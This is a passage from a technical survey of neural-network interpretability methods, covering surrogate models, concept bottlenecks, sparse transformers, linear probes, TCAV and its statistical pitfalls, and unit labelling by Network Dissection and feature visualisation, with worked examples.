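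Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, measured fidelity before interpreting a surrogate. They trained six language models to score essays by pupils in Grades 6 and 8, two for each of three writing prompts. One model in each pair scored "Expression" and the other scored "Conventions", such as grammar and usage. Each prompt had about 12,700 essays. Hemenway and Wolfe then described each essay by 61 measurable features, including sentence length and vocabulary, and tried four ways of reproducing the models' scores from these features.

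| Surrogate | R² across the six models |
|---|---|
| Linear model on six groups of features, chosen in advance | .33 to .57 |
| Linear model on clusters of correlated features | .26 to .55 |
| Linear model on statistical factors | .43 to .86 |
| Random forest on the individual features | .81 to .95 |

The forest was scored on held-out essays, while the other surrogates were scored on the essays used to fit them, so the forest's real lead is probably larger. The six groups have sensible names and are much easier to read, but choosing them for that reason means interpreting a model that misses roughly half of the variation in the scores.

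The forest leaves 5% to 19% of the variance unexplained. Hemenway and Wolfe conclude that their findings describe only the part of the scoring that the forest reproduces. They also warn that a feature's low importance doesn't show that the network ignores the aspect of writing it measures, since the network may respond to something that none of the 61 features captures.

This caution is right, but the part that the forest does reproduce also needs caution. A forest of 100 trees, each up to ten levels deep, is not readable, so Hemenway and Wolfe explained it with SHAP values. These values explain the forest's imitation of the network rather than the network itself. The most important feature for all six models was "cohesion strength", which combines the overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Long, well-connected essays tend to be good in other ways, so the forest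 could predict scores from this feature even if the network responded to something else.

For the Conventions models, features that matched the scoring rubric accounted for only 12% to 18% of the importance of the top 15 features. Hemenway and Wolfe can't tell whether the models give grammar too little weight, the features measure it badly, or their own matching of features to the rubric was incomplete. Adding grammatical errors to the essays and scoring them again would help settle this.

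### Agreement on familiar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model that closely agrees with a network still does so on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 200,000 strings of correctly matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network had to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

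At each position in the text, a transformer computes a query vector and a key vector, and it takes most information from the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors in the second of the network's two layers, keeping only the directions in which they varied most. Researchers often do this to plot and interpret a network's activations. With just four directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on strings with familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original still answered almost perfectly, but the simplified version often gave different answers.

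Another simplification made each position take information only from its best match. It agreed closely with the original network except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher who studied this version would overestimate what the network can do in new situations, instead of underestimating it as with the first version.

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java functions, and simplified one attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention layer) at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. One head seemed to help the network copy words from earlier in the function. When they simplified it, agreement on repeated words was only 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages. Deeper nesting in Java did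 not clearly lower agreement, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

A likely reason for the gaps is that the directions that vary most on familiar data are not always the ones the network needs on unfamiliar data. A surrogate can also produce the right outputs through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a kind of replacement model that researchers use to trace a network's computation. When tested on a toy network with known workings, the replacement matched the network's behaviour but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

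### Does a true explanation of an accurate model describe the world?

Scientists often use explanations of a network to draw conclusions about the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference fails even if the network is perfectly accurate and the explanation perfectly faithful. We measure accuracy by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produces the outcomes, so neither can show that the network works in the same way.

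They give three cases:

1. Networks trained by DeGrave and colleagues to detect a viral infection in chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label left and right, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Heatmaps reported this reliance correctly. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.
2. Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital that anyone can test. A network that recognises the posture will pass every test. Only a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would expose it, and somebody would have to arrange that deliberately.
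3. Suppose a network agrees with the phenomenon on every input but computes its answers by different steps. A faithful description of those steps would be false of the phenomenon.

The argument depends mostly on the third case, which we can test with the two arithmetic programs for a² − b². Suppose nature follows the steps of one and the network those of the other. An account of the network's steps is then false of nature, as Oh and Jin claim, but an account of how the network's output depends on its inputs is still true of nature. For example, raising a positive a raises the result in both. Oh and Jin include causal and counterfactual organisation in what they call structure, and a network that gives the right output for every input, even inputs that someone has deliberately changed, gets at least this part of it right.

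How well accuracy supports claims about the world therefore depends largely on which inputs it was measured on. Suppose the lender's network predicts defaults partly from postcode. Its accuracy on ordinary applicants doesn't show that moving house would change anyone's chance of repaying. But if a housing programme moved borrowers at random, and the network's predictions changed with their postcodes and were still correct, that would be good evidence that where people live affects whether they repay. Oh and Jin would count this experiment as outside evidence, which they agree can support claims about the world. It is also a test of accuracy, though, so the two are less distinct than their argument suggests.

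They consider the reply that scientists could build known causes into the network's design, and answer that the explanation would then only repeat what the scientists had assumed. Their conclusion seems right for a network's internal steps and for any network tested only on observational data. Such explanations can still suggest hypotheses to test with other evidence. The argument matters less to the lender's regulator, who wants to know what the network does, not why people default.

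### Using a readable model instead

Instead of relying on a surrogate, the regulator could require the lender to use an interpretable model. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should design models to be interpretable from the start, and that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. She gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where interpretable models might replace black boxes.

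*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case more bluntly. It expresses doubt that any high-stakes decision requires a black box, and criticizes most people for never trying to build a readable model. In one of its examples, Google replaced the official air quality index with a company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. That example is partly about secrecy, which is a separate problem because a company can also keep a simple formula secret.

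The limits of fidelity support Rudin's argument for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. If a tree always agreed with the lender's network, the lender could use the tree instead. If it agrees 95% of the time, it gives a different decision from the network for one applicant in 20. If the lender uses the tree to make its decisions, fidelity no longer matters, because the tree's rules are the actual reasons for every decision.

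A readable model may be less accurate than a network, though TREPAN's trees, which were trained on the networks' answers, were at most three percentage points less accurate. They were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, so a network can be useful for training the readable model that replaces it. A hospital might well give up a few points of accuracy for a tree that its doctors can check.

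Readable models are harder to build for images and text. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that readable models were long limited to simple types, such as linear models, which could not handle complex language tasks. Readable designs also don't help explain a network already in use, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the readability of these designs needs testing too.

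Rudin's argument is strongest for data like loan applications, where each input has a clear meaning and trying a readable model takes little effort. For images and text, the argument depends on whether researchers can build large networks that are readable.

### Deciding through named concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. The first part of such a network turns the input into scores for concepts that people have chosen, and the second part predicts the answer from those scores alone. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, use the example of knee X-rays. The first part scores signs that doctors look for, such as the state of the joint space and bony growths, and the second part grades the severity of the disease. Training minimises

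loss on the answer + λ × loss on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count. This requires people to label every training image for every concept, which is expensive. In return, a doctor who sees a wrong concept score can correct it, and the network will recompute the grade.

The scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose one hospital sends in more severe cases. For equally narrow joints, the network could give a score of 0.91 on that hospital's X-rays and 0.90 on all others. The loss on the concepts would barely change, but the second part could learn to identify the hospital from that difference. A doctor would see an ordinary score for joint space and couldn't tell from it that the hospital had affected the grade.

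Sinha and Zhang report that Mahinpei and colleagues found significant leakage when networks learned the concepts and the answer together, even when the concepts were uncorrelated. One suggested cause is that the list of concepts is too short to cover all the useful information in an image, so the network encodes the rest in the concept scores. Some researchers therefore add unnamed concepts, or a side channel that connects the image directly to the answer. This may reduce leakage, but part of the decision then bypasses the named concepts.

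A concept score may not come from the part of the image that shows the concept. When Raman and colleagues covered that part, the networks still produced values for the concept, presumably based on the rest of the image. None of the ten designs that Sinha and Zhang compare meets all six of their criteria, which include preventing leakage and resisting small changes to the input.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

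In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make a network's steps readable without choosing concepts in advance. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

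They then searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each of 20 simple tasks with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a quotation had 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects the opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head passes this information to the end of the quotation.

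Gao and colleagues' most convincing evidence comes from a different circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from open brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full network did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

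In a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but questioned whether the search finds what the network really does. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that could do a nonsense task, completing sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when", with over 95% accuracy. The sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes.

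Drori also searched for circuits that complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only sentences about a man and a woman. On sentences about two people of the same sex, the full network was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They apparently output the pronoun opposite to the second person's sex, which works only when one person is a man and the other a woman. As in the bracket experiments, agreement on one set of inputs did not extend to another. Drori set the unused units to zero instead of their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Drori also stresses that the flaw is in the search and not necessarily in sparse training.

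Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect, with at most 25% in the places it excluded. In repeated tests on new text, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helped, but the method still found no reliable short rule for most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models.

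Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. They have begun using sparse models to study existing ones instead, by training a sparse model alongside a dense one and translating between their activations. In one early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark.

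### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) built a concept bottleneck into Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. They trained a program to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 33,000 concepts, because people could not label that much data by hand.

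Just before the output, the model combines its concepts by addition. If its activations h are a sum of concept directions eₖ, each multiplied by that concept's activation cₖ, plus an unnamed remainder r, then the score for a word with output weights w is

h·w = Σₖ cₖ(eₖ·w) + r·w

This gives each concept's exact contribution to the choice of each word. It doesn't explain how the earlier layers compute the activations cₖ, which could contain leaked information, as the X-ray scores could.

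Steerling-8B makes less of the computation readable than weight sparsity does, but with a far smaller penalty. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison can't separate the effect of interpretability from the effect of less training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues ran a better test by training smaller models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute. The module imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale. They also report that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unnamed remainder, though these results come from the developer's own measures.

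## Does the network use a concept that a person can name?

Importance scores and extracted rules mostly describe a network in terms of its input features, but people often want to ask about concepts that aren't input features. For example, an eye doctor may want to know whether a network that grades eye scans relies on laser scars. To test for a concept like this, a person collects examples of it and looks for it in the network's activations.

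A network can encode a concept without using it. A layer *encodes* a concept if a simple classifier can read the concept from the layer's activations. The network *uses* the concept if changing how the layer represents it changes the output. Suppose a layer of the lender's network has two units. The first unit's activation rises with debt, the second unit is active only for self-employed applicants, and the refusal score equals the first unit's activation. The layer encodes self-employment perfectly, but the network doesn't use it, because changing the second unit's activation doesn't change the score.

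### Reading a concept from a layer

Researchers test for encoding with a *linear probe*, which predicts from a layer's activations h whether an input shows the concept:

P(concept) = σ(w·h + b)

Researchers train only the probe's w and b, leave the network unchanged, and measure the probe's accuracy on new examples. As with fidelity, high accuracy means little if one answer is very common.

A probe might also learn the concept from its training examples instead of finding it already encoded in the layer. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a fixed random label, so "dog" might always have label 7, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. A language model wouldn't encode random labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

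The first probe's accuracy minus the second's is called *selectivity*. Suppose one kind of probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while another scores 94% and 70%. The second kind gives better evidence that the layer encodes parts of speech, although it is slightly less accurate. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, a 2018 language model, were often not selective. Linear probes were generally more selective than probes with hidden layers.

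To find out that the lender's network does not use self-employment, we have to look at what the rest of the network does with the activations. Even a perfectly selective probe would not show this.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned the linear probe into a test of use called TCAV. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, it works on a network that someone has already trained. To test whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" class, an analyst takes these steps:

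1. Collect a probe set, which consists of pictures with stripes and random pictures for comparison.
2. Run both groups through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
4. For each zebra picture x, compute the gradient of the "zebra" logit with respect to the layer's activations, and take its dot product with v: S(x) = gradient · v. This is the directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move in the direction of stripes.
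5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

Suppose the layer has two units, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four zebra pictures. The table gives each picture's directional derivative and the results for a second CAV that the analyst estimates from a new set of random pictures.

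| Gradient for the picture | With CAV (0.6, 0.8) | With CAV (0.40, 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| (0.2, −0.1) | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| TCAV score | 3/4 | 2/4 |

The two CAVs are only about 13 degrees apart, but three of the four signs change. The average derivative changes less, from 0.185 to 0.162. TCAV counts only signs, so a derivative of 0.04 counts as much as one of 0.70. Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could instead use a measure based on the derivatives' sizes.

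A score of 1 therefore means that stripes raise the logit for every zebra picture, though possibly by very little. The score is even less informative in the last layer before the logits, where each logit is usually a linear function of the activations. The logit's gradient is then the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

The t-test is necessary because any two groups of pictures produce a CAV, even two random groups. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test eliminated it. The test only checks whether the result is stable across sets of random pictures, not whether the CAV stands for stripes.

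Researchers can check a CAV by ranking other pictures according to how closely their activations align with it. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the CAV had picked up what chief executives wear.

### Captions, heatmaps and eye scans

TCAV gave many expected results on GoogLeNet and a related network, such as the importance of red for fire engines. It also gave a high score to "female" for the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. Thirty pictures of each concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested.

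These results are plausible, but nobody knew the right answers in advance. Kim and colleagues therefore trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. In one dataset, the caption always named the right class. In the others, a random word replaced it with some probability, up to 100%. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network should do well only if it relied on the picture rather than the caption.

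For cabs, all four networks relied mostly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it. This is good evidence, though it comes from only four networks and two concepts that are very easy to separate.

They also asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption was more important to a network. Participants were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study is strong evidence that heatmaps can mislead people, but it doesn't directly compare heatmaps with TCAV, because participants weren't given TCAV scores to interpret. The task is also easier with TCAV, because the analyst has already named the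 two concepts and only needs to know which one matters more.

The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like it to give these aneurysms less weight. The TCAV result fits the errors well, but a stronger test would be to remove the aneurysms from the scans and see whether the grade fell.

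### Different answers in different layers

Each CAV belongs to one layer, and the analyst has to choose which. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether CAVs in two layers can ever represent exactly the same thing. If f computes the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's activations a, the CAVs v₁ and v₂ are consistent when

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input

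Adding v₁ in the earlier layer then has the same effect as adding v₂ in the later one. They prove that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁. A trained network is very unlikely to compute such a function. They searched ResNet-50, another image classifier, for the v₂ that best matched a CAV for stripes in the earlier layer, and even the best match was not fully consistent.

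Exact consistency is a strict requirement, and two CAVs that fail the test could still give similar TCAV scores. How often the scores conflict matters more. To study this, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of artificial images containing simple objects. They chose each object's colour, shape, texture and position, and decided which of these properties defined each class.

For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. The layers split evenly between positive and negative influence for only 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements, and 2.1% in a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs. But at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority for 23% of combinations in Elements and 14%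 in the ResNet-50.

He, Sinha and colleagues (*GCAV*, 2025) try to remove these conflicts. They compress the CAVs from all layers into a common format, merge them into one vector, and translate it back into a CAV for each layer. But they train the merging step to reduce the variance of TCAV scores across layers, so more uniform scores don't show that the scores are right. If different layers represent different aspects of a concept, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, forcing the scores to agree could hide a real difference. It seems safer to compute CAVs in several layers and report any conflict, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend.

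### Red triangles

A CAV can also represent more than one concept, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other objects were. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related in the first network and were slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

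The class "striped triangles" depended only on texture and shape. In the first network, only the concepts "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers, but in the second, "red" had high scores too. The second network nevertheless classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to use the colour.

This shows that the network doesn't need red, but red could still raise the logit a little. In that dataset every red object is a triangle, so red is evidence of a triangle. Changing the colour of some triangles and measuring the logit would show whether red affects it.

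A concept can get a perfect TCAV score even when the network ignores it. In the lender's two-unit layer, the refusal score equals the first activation, so its gradient is (1, 0) for every applicant. Suppose the self-employed people in the probe set also have more debt, and their average activations are higher by 0.6 in the first unit and 0.8 in the second. Analysts often use this difference between averages, (0.6, 0.8), as the CAV. The directional derivative is then 0.6 for every applicant, so self-employment gets a TCAV score of 1. The t-test would not reveal the error if every new sample had the same difference in debt. An analyst could avoid it by comparing self-employed people with employees who have similar debts, because the CAV would then point along the second unit and the derivative would be 0.

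Position can become part of a CAV in the same way. If the striped objects in a probe set are all on the left of the image, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". For a class that required striped triangles on the left, CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right were often not significant. Nicolson and colleagues suggest plotting the size of the CAV's entries at each position in the image to see which regions it depends on.

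### The choice of examples

Different probe sets can give quite different CAVs for the same concept (Ramaswamy and colleagues, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2023, cited in Wenkmann and Garreau, *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. In their studies with people, explanations became much less useful beyond about 32 concepts, although some methods use hundreds. This limit matters less for TCAV, where an analyst usually tests a few concepts at a time, than for methods that describe a class by a long weighted list of concepts.

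The choice of comparison pictures also affects how accurate the linear classifiers are. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed CAVs for features that doctors look for, such as irregular streaks. The classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate with random comparison pictures, but accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% with pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

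But the better classifiers produced strange CAVs. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to that of any other concept. This is likely because both CAVs came from comparisons with the same pictures without vascular structures, so both partly represent the presence of such structures. Kim and colleagues' relative TCAV, which trains the classifier to separate two related concepts from each other, might help here.

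Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of CAVs can give meaningful TCAV scores for the medical features, because one set came from inaccurate classifiers and the other didn't seem to represent the named features. An analyst who looked only at the scores would probably have believed them, because many agreed across layers and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

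In the worst case, someone could choose the comparison examples to get the score they want. Suppose the CAV is again a difference between averages, and the striped pictures have an average activation of (1, 1). If the comparison pictures have an average of (0.4, 0.2), the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and the score for the four zebra pictures is 3/4. If the comparison average is (1.6, 1.8) instead, the CAV is (−0.6, −0.8) and the score is 1/4.

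Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, demonstrated this weakness by attacking a network that classifies small pictures. They manipulated the CAV to push the directional derivatives for three classes towards signs they had picked beforehand. Because they optimised for the worst result, the attack doesn't show how much an ordinary choice of random pictures matters.

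### Why more examples may not help

Even an honest analyst gets a somewhat different CAV from each random sample. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random examples. They found the same in experiments with images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, but the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling beyond a certain number of examples.

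The cause is inputs whose true directional derivative is close to zero. *α-TCAV*, by Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), analyses this with a simple model. For a given picture, the measured derivative S follows a normal distribution with mean μ, which is the true derivative, and variance σ²/N. The picture counts as positive with probability

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N × μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ is 0.1 and σ is 1, the probability is 84% with 100 examples and 99.9% with 900. If μ is 0, it is 50% for any number of examples. The measured derivative gets closer and closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin toss.

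Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, since the variance falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that each run then has fewer examples and a noisier CAV. They prefer to compute one CAV from all the examples and replace each picture's vote of 0 or 1 with a gradual one:

vote = Φ(S/τ)

where τ is the standard error of S for that picture. A derivative far above zero still counts as almost 1, but one near zero counts as about 1/2. Under their model, and with no prior preference for any value of μ, the vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive. If we assume for simplicity that τ is 0.2 for all four zebra pictures, the two CAVs in the earlier table give scores of 0.64 and 0.62, instead of 0.75 and 0.50.

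They also propose a flatter curve, Φ(S/(τ√(s − 1))), which gives the same average result as splitting the examples into s runs. Their formulas imply these variances for the vote of a perfectly neutral picture, with s = 5:

| Method | Variance for a neutral picture |
|---|---|
| Standard TCAV, one CAV | 0.25 |
| Average of five runs | 0.05 |
| Gradual vote, Φ(S/τ) | 0.083 |
| Flatter gradual vote | 0.032 |

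The flatter vote has the lowest variance, about a third less than averaging five runs. None of these variances falls as N grows, because τ shrinks at the same rate as S. The gradual votes reduce the randomness in the score but don't remove it, so an analyst should still report how much the score varies between samples.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on bird photographs, using ten attributes and ten species. The flatter vote again had the lowest variance, and standard TCAV had the highest. The gradual votes hardly changed how the attributes ranked, so the choice of method matters mainly for concepts with little or no effect.

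In the same experiment, the researchers computed an attribute's direction by comparing birds within each species. The share of positive derivatives sometimes differed considerably from the result for all birds together, so a CAV from the pooled pictures may partly represent the species that tend to have the attribute. These methods can't correct that error. More pictures of the same kind would make such a CAV more precise, but it would still point in the wrong direction.

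### Predictions against measured effects

TCAV predicts how the network's output would change if its activations moved slightly along the CAV. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) checked how well such predictions match the effect of changing the concept in the input itself. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked people to rewrite them so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became good, bad or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. The collection contains 15,089 texts, including the originals.

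They trained several language models to predict a review's rating, then measured how the prediction changed between two versions of the same review. For BERT, a language model from 2018, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, while the same change in noise raised it by 0.75. The effects on people's own ratings were similar, at 1.84 stars for food and 0.72 for noise.

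Each explanation method had to predict the change for every pair of reviews without seeing the rewritten version. Abraham and colleagues scored it by the average distance between the predicted and measured changes, using one distance for the direction of the change, one for its size and one for both. The methods included TCAV and a simple baseline. To predict what happens when the food in a review becomes bad, the baseline finds a different review with bad food that matches on the other three aspects, and takes the difference between the network's outputs for the two reviews.

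On BERT, the baseline was the best method overall. The only other methods to match the best result on any of the three distances were INLP and a linear model that predicts the network's output from the four aspects. TCAV did not match it on any. INLP, which repeatedly trains linear classifiers to find a concept in the activations and removes the directions they find, tied for first on the direction of the change.

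The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage. Abraham and colleagues adapted it to return directional derivatives for each possible rating instead of the share of derivatives that are positive. This version receives the review and the concept, but not the change that people made to the review. For a review that praises the food, it therefore gives the same prediction whether people turned the praise into criticism or removed any mention of the food. BERT's predicted rating fell by an average of 1.90 stars when the food was criticized and 0.82 when it wasn't mentioned.

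The result is strong evidence against using TCAV's derivatives to predict how much a real change would matter. It is weaker evidence against the original TCAV score, which only concerns the sign of the effect across a class. The baseline succeeded with only the network's outputs and labels for the concepts, so an analyst who has labelled examples can compare matched pairs first and use TCAV for concepts such as streaks in a skin lesion, where good matches are hard to find.

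## What do a network's individual units respond to?

TCAV starts with a concept and tests whether the network uses it. Researchers can also start with a single unit and look for a concept that describes when it is active. If every unit had a reliable label, such as "dog" or "wheel", people could trace how a network combines these concepts into a decision. Researchers find labels by comparing a unit's activity with labelled images, by generating an image that activates it strongly, or by having a language model describe the inputs that activate it.

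### Matching units to labelled images

In an image network, a unit is usually a filter applied at every position, so it produces a map of activations. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare this map with the places where a concept appears. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for more than 1,000 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels. Their method has four steps:

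1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation level T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the region M where the activation is at least T.
3. For each concept, compare M with the region L that has the concept's label. The score is the intersection over union, IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, where |·| counts pixels and the sums run over the images.
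4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 1,500, and 500 pixels are in both regions. The union has 2,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, because two regions of the same size reach it if they share only about 8% of their pixels. Even the units that Bau and colleagues display on their project page for house, dog, train, plant and airplane have IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293. But a correct label can still have a low IoU, because a unit marks only about 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, the IoU can't be much above 0.1 even when every marked pixel is correct.

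People also checked the method's labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They looked at 15 highlighted image patches per unit and judged whether the label described most of them. In the last layer of filters, 71% of the method's labels passed, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units that people could describe consistently, 194 of the 256 in the last layer. The method is also limited to labels in Broden. It labelled one unit "chequered" where people had written "windows".

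Single units are much easier to label than random directions in a layer's activations. If they weren't, labelling single units would make little sense. Bau and colleagues compared the two by randomly rotating the activations of AlexNet's last layer of filters, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The network's outputs stay the same if the next layer reverses the rotation, so two networks with identical outputs can differ greatly in how readable their units are.

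The labels also reflect what a network needs for its task. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no units that detected colours. However, a label describes only when a unit is active, not how the rest of the network uses it. Bau and colleagues studied the causal role of units in a 2020 follow-up paper.

### Generating an image that activates a unit

Feature visualisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, doesn't require labelled images. It searches for the image x that maximises

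a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a regulariser that penalises unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, it computes the gradient of this expression with respect to the pixels and changes them slightly in the direction that increases it.

Without a regulariser, the result usually looks like noise, because many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then adds the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the sum by 15, though a person would barely see the difference. Besides adding a penalty, researchers shift and rotate the image at random during the search, so that only patterns that still work after these changes keep activating the unit. The final picture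 therefore depends partly on researchers' choices about what an image should look like.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether these synthetic images help people predict a unit's activation. Ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least, and chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

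A second experiment with 23 people had similar results, and experts did no better than lay participants. The comparison seems fair even though one of the methods and the questions both used photographs, because anyone who wants to know how a network treats photographs needs to make these same predictions. However, it makes both methods look better than they are, because the two photographs in each question came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations.

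### Are larger networks easier to read?

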